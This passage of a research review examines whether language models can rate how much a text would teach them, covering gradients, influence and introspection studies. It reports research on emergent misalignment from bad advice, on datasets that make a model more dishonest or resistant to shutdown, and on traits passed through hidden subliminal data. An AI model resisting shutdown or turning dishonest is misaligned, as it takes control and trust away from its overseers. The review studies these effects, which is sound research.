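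A later method, *Meta-rater* (2025), combines 25 quality scores and learns how much weight to give each. Educational value received the largest weight, but this was only 5.64 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under equal weighting, so no single rating comes close to capturing what makes data useful for training.

### Ratings and the size of the gradient

*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison we want. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of instructions from 1 to 10. The researchers then took the 200 highest-rated and 200 lowest-rated examples from the WizardLM dataset and computed their gradients in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B.

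They measured two properties of the gradient for each table of attention parameters. Such a gradient is itself a table, and a standard calculation splits it into independent patterns, each with a size called a singular value. The *nuclear norm* is the sum of these sizes. The *effective rank* is roughly the number of patterns that contribute:

exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a pattern's share of the total size. Four patterns of size 1 have a nuclear norm of 4 and an effective rank of 4. A single pattern of size 4 has the same nuclear norm but an effective rank of 1.

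The instructions that GPT-4o rated as difficult had *smaller* gradients than the easy ones. In the attention key matrix, the gradients' nuclear norm averaged 1.9, compared with 3.5 for the easy instructions, and their effective rank was 92, compared with 19. Three other measures of data quality gave the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that good data produces small gradients that point in many directions.

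Length could explain much of this. Difficult instructions often need long responses, and this experiment averages the loss over the response's tokens, which tends to shrink the gradient as responses get longer. Each token also adds at most one pattern to the gradient, so a short exchange can't have a high effective rank. Li and colleagues chose the two groups by rating without matching them for length, so GPT-4o's ratings may have predicted the gradients mainly because they predicted response length.

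The difference in size also disappeared in Magpie, a cleaner dataset, where difficult and easy instructions both had a nuclear norm of 1.7 for the same table, although the effective rank was still somewhat higher for the difficult ones. If Qwen had rated difficult instructions as more important for its learning, its ratings would have been higher where gradients were smaller on WizardLM, and nearly unrelated to gradient size on Magpie. These comparisons use only the extremes of each dataset, so they don't show how well ratings and gradients agree for the examples in between.

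A score calculated from Qwen's own predictions separated the gradients better than GPT-4o's ratings did. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced this score, which is high when an instruction does little to help the model predict the response. When Li and colleagues used it to divide WizardLM, the nuclear norm for the key table was 1.3 in one group and 6.1 in the other, a nearly fivefold difference. The difference with GPT-4o's ratings was less than twofold. This method selects data using the probabilities of the model being trained, without asking the model to rate the data.

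Length can also make ratings look better than they are. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples by each of four simple measures and trained separate models on the low, middle and high thirds, with equal numbers of tokens in each. The most reliable predictor of training value was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt. A rater that simply gave higher scores to long responses to short prompts could therefore appear to understand what a model learns.

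Necula and colleagues found that this length ratio could distort another measure, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. In one dataset, examples with moderate similarity seemed to be the most useful. But nearly half of the examples with the highest length ratio were in that group, and the group's advantage disappeared when the researchers removed them. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, but a test of self-ratings can easily avoid the problem by matching texts for both prompt and response length.

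### Ratings and influence

A text with a small gradient can still have a large effect on a particular skill, so ratings might match influence better than they match gradient size. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested this on code by comparing GPT-4o's ratings of the samples' educational value, from 1 to 5, with the samples' influence on several programming tasks.

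Average influence tended to fall as the rating rose from 1 to 4. On one task, writing Java functions, it rose, but the differences between ratings were too small to matter. The study concludes that GPT-4o's ratings don't effectively separate samples with high and low influence. This was a hard test for the ratings, though, because as many as 90 per cent of the samples received a 1 or a 2. Comparing samples in pairs might have revealed differences within that group.

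In both studies, the gradient or influence score only estimates what training does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked their estimates by retraining. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful data starts to behave badly in other situations. After fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers to about 45 per cent of unrelated test questions.

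The researchers estimated each example's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained the model with 12 random seeds. The rate of harmful answers fell to about 40 per cent when they removed the most influential examples and rose to almost 55 per cent when they removed the least influential, so the influence scores reflected real differences between examples.

A language model then rated the examples on five qualities: how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was, and how confident the advice sounded. Wrongness and confidence correlated only moderately with influence. Training on examples chosen by these ratings changed the model's behaviour less than training on examples chosen by influence.

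The examples help explain why the correlation was moderate. One of the most influential was advice to a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential was a recommendation that a software engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginner's course. A rater can see that the first is more obviously wrong. But many examples are obviously wrong, and the ratings didn't explain why some of them affected the model much more than others.

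Recognizing bad data is a different task from recognizing influential data. On an equal mix of good and bad advice, a separate classifier called WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while the influence scores reached 0.917. Yet removing the examples with the highest influence scores reduced harmful behaviour slightly more than removing those WildGuard rated worst.

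### Why the identity of the model matters

None of these raters was the model being trained, and none was asked to rate a text's value to itself. This could be a serious handicap, because Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ from one model to another. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Removing examples also generally worked best when the scores came from the model being retrained.

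Hu and colleagues suspect that a token's importance depends mostly on the text. That may be true for facts in news articles, but whether a piece of bad advice changes a model's character doesn't seem to depend mostly on the text. If different examples matter for two models, a rater that gives each example a single score can't be right about both. A model could do better if it consulted its own internal state, but these experiments didn't test whether any model does that.

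*Grad Detect* (2026) compares models' answers about themselves with their gradients as ways to predict whether they will answer trivia questions correctly. When asked whether they could answer a question, the models said yes about 78 per cent of the time, whether or not they answered it correctly. A detector based on gradients did better. The comparison somewhat favoured the detector, because it used average gradients from examples already sorted into categories, while the models judged each question unaided. A yes-or-no answer also hides any difference between a confident yes and a doubtful one. The result shows that gradients can contain information missing from a model's answer, at least when the question is about correctness.

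## Reports about text the model has just read

Gradient norm tends to rise with surprisal, so a model that can't report how well it predicted a text is unlikely to report accurately how large its gradient on that text would be, unless it guesses well from general knowledge. Reports about surprisal are also easier to check than reports about learning, because an experimenter can read an open model's probabilities without training it.

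### Asking models which words they expect

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the same models gave those sentences. The study tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training them for the task.

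The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". A model's *measured preference* for the first sentence is

ln P(S₁) − ln P(S₂)

which is the total surprisal of the second sentence minus that of the first. To get the model's *stated preference*, the researchers asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the log probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They asked each question with the sentences in both orders. Suppose a model favours the grammatical sentence by 0.8 to 0.2 when it comes first and by 0.6 to 0.4 when it comes second. Its preferences are 1.39 and 0.41, with an average of 0.90. Averaging cancels any habit of choosing whichever option comes first.

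Models picked the correct sentence more often than chance both when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences and when they asked the model, but the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. Comparing probabilities was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and asking was more accurate for larger ones. Large models may therefore have information about grammar that the probabilities of whole sentences don't fully reflect. An answer that uses this information is more likely to identify the correct sentence, but it is a less accurate report of the model's own probabilities.

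Song and colleagues then excluded the easy pairs, on which almost every model and method gave the same answer. On the remaining 294 pairs, the correlation between stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model.

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can sense its own surprise. Each item consisted of the start of a text and two possible next words. One sentence, about Van Gogh proposing to a woman, could end in "marriage" or "fielder". In this experiment, the measured preference is exactly the difference in surprisal between the two words. The researchers built 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, news from October 2024, nonsense sentences with roughly normal grammar, and random sequences of words. Large models chose the real ending almost every time on Wikipedia and news, by both methods. When asked about the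 nonsense and the random words, where neither ending is correct, models chose each ending about half the time.

### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model's answers could match its own probabilities better than they match another model's simply because no other model is as similar to it. To control for this, Song and colleagues included versions of OLMo that had trained on the same data in a different order. They checked whether each version's stated preferences matched its own measured preferences better than those of the other OLMo models. The comparison covered versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

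| Test | Correlation with other OLMo models' probabilities | Correlation with its own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, harder pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Across all 21 models, one model's answers predicted another's probabilities better when the two models' probabilities were more alike. After allowing for this, the researchers found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. On the harder grammar pairs, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was about 0.05 lower than expected from the trend for unrelated models. The researchers also found no advantage among models with at least 70 billion parameters.

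The comparison with near-twins is fair, but it could easily miss a weak form of access. Suppose a model's answers depend only on its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.18, and those probabilities correlate with its twin's at 0.95. The answers should then correlate with the twin's probabilities at about 0.17. That difference of 0.01 is about as large as the difference for random words in the table. Less similar models leave more room for an advantage to appear, but that analysis assumes a straight-line relation between similarity and prediction. A model compared with itself is always at the far end of that line, where a slight curve could hide an advantage.

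For self-ratings, the low correlations are a bigger problem than the missing advantage. A correlation of 0.4 means the measured preference accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the stated preference. If models can't report the difference in surprisal between two words more accurately than this, they probably can't combine the surprisal of all the words in a news item into an accurate rating.

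However, most of the questions asked which sentence or word was *better*, and only some asked which the model was more likely to produce. A model could answer the first kind correctly from its knowledge of English, without consulting its own predictions. Showing two nearly identical sentences in one prompt also changes the surprisal that the model could sense, because the first sentence makes most of the second easy to predict. The researchers, however, measured each sentence's probability separately. Experimenters who test self-ratings should therefore also measure surprisal inside the rating prompt, where the instructions may have changed it.

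Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might succeed, and they tested only models from 2024. Lindsey considers these results alongside the advantage that Binder and colleagues found. In Lindsey's view, models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. This view is consistent with both sets of results, since a nearly identical model would have learned nearly the same concepts.

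### Importance for a summary

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* asks models directly how important information is, but for a summary rather than for learning. The researchers had 13 models summarize 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. Only models that could handle long documents summarized the transcripts. The researchers limited each summary to 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 words, on the idea that a model with less room will drop the least important information first.

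To track which information the summaries kept, the researchers used GPT-4o to help write 10 to 21 general questions for each kind of document. One question for clinical trials was about the main intervention. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. If an answer contained four claims and the summary supported three, the question scored 0.75 for that summary. Even 10-word summaries usually covered the focus of a trial, while details of its design mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more.

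The researchers then asked the models to rate the same questions from 1 to 5 for importance, and gave 18 human experts nearly the same instructions. The table gives average correlations over the document types:

| Model | Between its own repeated ratings | Between its ratings and its summaries | Between its ratings and the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
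| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Overall average | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Unstable ratings explain only part of the mismatch with the summaries. GPT-4o's repeated ratings correlated with each other at 0.76, and the scores from its summaries did so at 0.98. Noise alone would therefore limit the correlation between ratings and summaries to about √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.86, but the actual correlation was 0.50.

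The models' ratings matched the experts' ratings about as well as they matched the models' own summaries, which suggests that the models' ratings came from general knowledge of what a good summary contains. For example, one question was how an astrophysics study's findings relate to existing theories. The model rated it 4.0 and the experts rated it 3.8, but its score based on the summaries was only 1.6 on the same scale.

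The experiment doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion about introspection, because the rating prompt wasn't about the model's own behaviour. The researchers told the model to imagine being an expert who has to summarize a certain kind of document, and gave it the list of questions but no document, so it was not reporting on a text it had just read. In a stronger test, researchers would show a model one document, ask which facts it would drop from a short summary, and then have it write the summary in a new conversation.

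The measure of behaviour also has weaknesses. The researchers compared the ratings with the 200-word summaries, which can keep most of the content of the clinical abstracts because those average only 290 words. The correlation averaged 0.30 for these abstracts and 0.42 for the meeting transcripts, which average nearly 11,000 words, so a model must leave out much more. The very high consistency of the summary scores is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because the scores are averages over many documents, which allowed even a baseline that chose content at random to reach 0.92. Agreement about individual claims is better evidence, and it was about 0.75 to 0.80 (where 1 is perfect) for repeated summaries by the same model.

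Even a perfect report of what belongs in a summary could be a poor self-rating. A summary of the news item should name Ilse Brandt whether or not the model has already learned that she is the mayor. But if it has, training on the item again would teach it much less.

### Which part of the prompt drove the answer?

Reports about input saliency don't concern learning either, but they do concern how the model processed a text.

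In early tests, researchers asked a model to list the words that mattered most, then compared the list with a saliency measure or deleted those words to see whether the answer changed. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) classes such lists as a type of self-explanation, along with step-by-step reasoning and descriptions of how a different input would change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests don't suit language models, partly because a small change in a prompt can affect the answer for unrelated reasons. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate.

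Experimenters can also plant a cue and measure its effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct option always came first in the prompt's examples. The models followed this pattern in their answers, but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

A model's explanations can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models which features of two records had determined whether they treated the records as a match, and which edits would change that decision. Claude 4.6's two kinds of explanation agreed relatively well, but a consistent false account of its decisions would produce the same agreement. Testing the explanations requires making the edits and checking whether the decision changes.

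### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran thousands of such checks on ordinary prompts. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and a stronger model looked for unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. One prompt contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the error.

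The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the model's description. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus investigated the smaller model, but the larger model investigated itself, so its improvement couldn't come from a stronger teacher.

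The researchers then tested both models on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. In one test, the user asked who was at fault in a personal dispute and added an opinion. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model answered and then predicted whether its answer would change without the cue. As a comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversation and made the same prediction. The table shows how often each model predicted a change:

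| Who predicted | Opinion cue, when it mattered | Opinion cue, when it didn't | Exam cue, when it mattered | Exam cue, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

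Before training, the smaller model said "yes" almost every time and the larger one almost never did, so their answers contained very little information. Training helped both, but the smaller model outperformed Opus only on opinion cues. The larger model still said "yes" too rarely, though its probabilities separated the cases better than its yes-or-no answers did. On new questions about ordinary prompts, both trained models had AUCs within 0.03 of Opus's.

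To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other, with 23,944 examples in each case. Both models learned how the target model tends to behave, but the target had no measurable advantage over the other model in predicting itself. The researchers suggest that an advantage might appear with more training data, once both models have learned the target's general behavior.

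Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a sensible test for such explanations, which is whether they help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. That paper finds that self-explanations help with predicting decisions about data in tables. On the more varied behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' study, the untrained models' explanations didn't help any of five observer models. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong. Asking a model for a number or a yes-or-no answer may therefore be a better way to get information from it than asking it to explain itself.

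### Training a model on its own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), some models did predict their own behavior better than outsiders could. In one task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to an exam question and trained models to predict whether their answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. In another, they replaced some of a model's activations while it read a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The model then predicted how its next word would change.

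The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct in full. "Target" is the model whose behaviour the prediction is about.

| Task | Target | Target itself, untrained | Target itself, trained | Other model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 30.2 | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0 | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 64.0 | 54.1 |
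| Replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 48.6 | 41.7 |

In three of the four rows, the trained target did better than the outside model. In the fourth, Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting how Llama would respond without a hint. Li and colleagues point out that each model still predicted itself better than it predicted the other. This can't be because one target was easier, since both models would then have done better on the same target. They conclude that privileged access helps but that a more capable outside model can overcome the advantage.

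A model could gain this advantage without detecting the hint's influence. It can predict its answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question and comparing that with the hinted one. Binder and colleagues proposed this self-simulation, which wouldn't give the model its gradient.

The advantage in the activation task also seems to depend little on reading the activations. When the researchers withheld them from the predicting model, Qwen's score on itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2. Each still scored higher on itself than the other model did with the activations. Most of the advantage therefore came from information the model already had about how it completes such sentences.

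In a third task, models described what kind of text activates an internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the feature's actual activity. When they gave the models whole activations instead of single features, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, and Qwen scored 21.1. A closely related model thus did about as well as the model itself, much as Song and colleagues found for word probabilities. The models may therefore be using knowledge that any similar model has, rather than self-knowledge.

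Models did learn faster when they were the target. With under 1 per cent of the training data for describing features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score and Qwen reached 35 per cent. A model may already have most of the information it needs and only have to learn to put it into words. If so, an untrained model's self-rating could greatly underestimate what the model can report.

### Before and after training

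An untrained model's answers can depend more on the wording of the question than on how the model behaves. When asked whether hints in exam questions would change its answers, untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change 99 per cent of the time in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, but only 0.4 per cent of the time in Li and colleagues' experiment. The prompts and hints differed, but both experiments included many cases where the answer changed and many where it didn't. Someone who used only one of these prompts might conclude that the model always reports being influenced, or that it never does.

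Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, one fine-tuned model learned to detect interventions almost perfectly. But a model could improve by learning the answer format, how often each answer is correct, or facts about the target's behaviour, none of which requires privileged access. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations built around the word whose removal affects the answer most. A model could learn to pick out such words from the text alone.

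An experimenter could train self-ratings similarly by calculating gradient norms for thousands of texts and training the model to predict them. The observer model and the text classifier described earlier should train on the same data. A nearly identical model would be a useful third comparison, since the original model might outperform the observer only because the two are so different.

But this training would also change the model, which could change the gradients it is supposed to report. Karvonen and colleagues faced a similar problem, because their questions described each model as it was before fine-tuning. In one run, they added a penalty that kept the model's behaviour on ordinary text almost unchanged, but its predictions didn't improve. The gradient norm can change even when the output doesn't, so the experimenter would have to recalculate the gradients after the training and compare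 the new ratings with both the old and the new gradients.

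## Reports and predictions about what training changes

A gradient describes one small training step, but people who ask what a text would teach a model usually want to know how the model would behave afterwards. Researchers have asked language models to predict changes in behavior before training and to describe them after it. Nearly all of these experiments use whole datasets, so they test what models know about the results of training rather than how well they rate a single text.

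### Predicting the side effects of a dataset

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. To find out how predictable such effects are, they built 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Every dataset makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset has only everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

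The researchers then showed datasets to stronger models and asked what training on each dataset would do. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each chose from the list of eight behaviours. For 20 per cent of the datasets, no version picked the behaviour the dataset was meant to cause. Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset without the list, and for 19 per cent of the datasets, none of its guesses matched the intended behaviour.

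Ye and colleagues also gave 64 of the datasets to 21 machine learning researchers:

| Predictor | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The middle column makes prediction look easier than it is. Most datasets caused several behaviours, and 67 per cent of those in this test made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so a predictor that always gave that answer would have been right slightly more often than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually chose shutdown resistance when it missed the intended behaviour. The last column is better evidence that a predictor learned something from the particular dataset, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than chance on that measure.

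These figures probably understate how well models can predict the effects of ordinary data. Some of the datasets came from an automated search that favoured effects that other language models failed to predict. Some effects also disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on the same dataset, and no predictor could have foreseen that from the text.

GPT-5.6 and Claude predicted the effects of training Qwen, so the experiment measures general knowledge about training, which is also what an observer model uses in a test of self-ratings. That knowledge may often be enough, because 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the researchers trained. But this share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effects GPT-5.6 predicted correctly and 53 per cent for those that all three versions got wrong. The effects that other models fail to predict therefore depend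 more on which model is being trained, which makes these datasets the best place to look for any advantage a model may have in predicting its own training.

### Traits that a reader can't find in the data

In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it. For example, a model that likes pandas writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to prefer pandas too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit the finding to Cloud and colleagues (2025), and say in *From Data to Behavior* that neither people nor the best language models can reliably spot such effects in the data.

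Wang and colleagues tested this with data that shifts a model's preferences towards pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. GPT-4o judged the data and detected none of the four preferences. However, people and language models had already removed every example that seemed related to the preference, which weakens this result.

The researchers also tried to predict the effects from the activations of the model they were about to train. They ran each training text through the model, recorded the activations at the last token and averaged them over the texts. They then added this average to the activations while the model answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?":

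ã = a + αh

Here a is the model's normal activation, h is the average from the training texts, and α sets the strength of the addition. The parameters stay the same throughout. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted from activations | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
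| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of change correctly in three of four cases. It greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York when the actual change was a steep fall. The researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, so the close matches are probably closer than a real forecast would be.

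Even so, the activations seem to contain some information about the effects of training that GPT-4o didn't find in the text. A model could in principle use this information in a self-rating, but the experiment doesn't show that any model does, because the researchers extracted the information by adding activations and never asked Qwen for a prediction.

The method also doesn't account for the amount of data. At a strength of 2, it predicted that Qwen would name Reagan 17.6 per cent of the time, whether the average came from 4 texts or 256. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that more data makes hidden influence stronger in real training.

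Feng and colleagues also found that subliminal learning is usually absent when training can adjust all of a model's parameters freely. It can become strong under *low-rank adaptation*, which trains a small add-on instead, or with a penalty that limits how far the model changes. The same list of numbers can therefore pass on a trait under one training method and not under another, so a model that rates the list without knowing the method can't be right in both cases.

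### Describing a tendency after training

A model might be able to describe the result of its training even if it couldn't have predicted that result. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on economic choices that always favoured the riskier option, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The training data never used words like "risk". When asked in new conversations to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97 per cent of the time. A copy trained to take the safer option always answered "cautious", while the original GPT-4o most often answered "balanced".

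The models also rated themselves on scales from 0 to 100, and those trained to take risks gave themselves higher ratings for risk-seeking than those trained to avoid risks. In a different experiment, GPT-4o learned to steer conversations so that the user would say a secret word, and could then report details of this goal.

But when the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the fine-tuned model tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly. Training may have made it more likely to describe anyone this way, not just itself. The researchers almost eliminated the problem by adding questions about six other people to the training data, with the answers GPT-4o would normally give. The model also stopped attributing its attitude to people who weren't in the new data.

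Self-ratings need a similar control. If a model rates the news item as less important for itself after being trained on it, the experimenter should check whether it also rates the item as less important for an unrelated model.

### Reporting learned preferences as numbers

Betley and colleagues trained models to extremes, so an accurate description only had to get the direction right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more precise reports. They gave 100 fictional or famous characters one kind of choice each, between two options that differ in five ways. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option with the higher score:

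score = Σ ωᵢ oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of an attribute and oᵢ is the option's value on it. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light and −40 for quiet, and the flats are otherwise equal. A flat with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for quiet scores 54 − 32 = 22. A darker, noisier flat with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26, so he takes that one.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and worked out the weights behind those choices, the *learned weights*. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had mostly picked up the preferences. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them ten times how heavily they were weighting each attribute and averaged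 the answers.

In a second round of fine-tuning, the models practised giving the correct weights for half of the characters, and the researchers tested them on the other half. The researchers also tested 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never trained on. The table gives the correlation between the weights in the models' reports and the weights behind their choices:

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
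|---|---|---|
| By the original model, about the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before practice at reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

This is the closest published case to checking a model's numerical self-rating against something it had learned. Because the weights were random, common sense was almost no help in guessing them, and the original models' near-zero correlations confirm this. The fine-tuned models' reports must therefore have depended on what they learned from the choices. The learned weights account for 29 per cent of the variation in the reports at a correlation of 0.54, and 55 per cent at 0.74. Some of the remaining mismatch is probably noise, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.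 In similar tests on people, the highest correlation so far is about 0.80.

The results for new characters are harder to interpret. They suggest that practice at reporting helps with preferences that fine-tuning didn't create. But when GPT-4o decides which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, it relies on beliefs that other models may share, so an observer model might have reported the weights behind its choice equally well.

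Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences too, without any connection between the choices and the reports. Atkinson and colleagues later looked for such a connection in a Qwen model with similar preferences, and found some overlap between the parameters behind its choices and those behind its reports.

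Even if these reports are accurate, they differ from self-ratings. The models described the combined result of 50 choices after training on them, while a self-rating is about a single text the model hasn't yet trained on.

### How much of a self-description is about the model?

Most of what a model learns is not a random preference planted by an experimenter. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict their ordinary behaviour. They used nine sets of tests and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. In one set, the user objected after the model answered exam questions correctly, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up its answer in each subject. They also asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements.

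The table gives average correlations over the models and tests:

| Prediction | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| Model about itself | Its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model | The model's behaviour in other situations | 0.28 |
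| Model about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves | The exact test items | 0.35 |

Extra information improved the models' predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The models' predictions from the exact items had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe AI assistants in general. Newer and more capable models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own, although the comparison is too imprecise to exclude a small improvement.

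The models may know more than the correlation of 0.04 suggests. On some tests, they nearly always denied that they would do anything wrong, and a model that gives the same answer every time scores zero whatever it knows. Models also rated themselves 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they rated AI agents in general for the same harmful behaviour. A similar bias could lead a model to understate how much bad career advice would change it, because a well-behaved assistant is supposed to resist bad advice.

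These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues. If a preference is random, a description of AI assistants in general can't match it, so an accurate report has to come from what the model learned. For ordinary behaviour, a general description is often roughly right, and models seem to rely on it. Rating how important an ordinary recipe or news item is for a model's own learning is more like describing ordinary behaviour than reporting a random preference, so we should expect untrained models to rate texts by what would be new to a typical language model. Those ratings could still be fairly accurate.

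### When training on reports changes the model

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the fine-tuning changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to 30 per cent of objections and learns to report this figure, but the fine-tuning lowers the rate to 20 per cent. Its report would then be accurate only for its behaviour before the fine-tuning.

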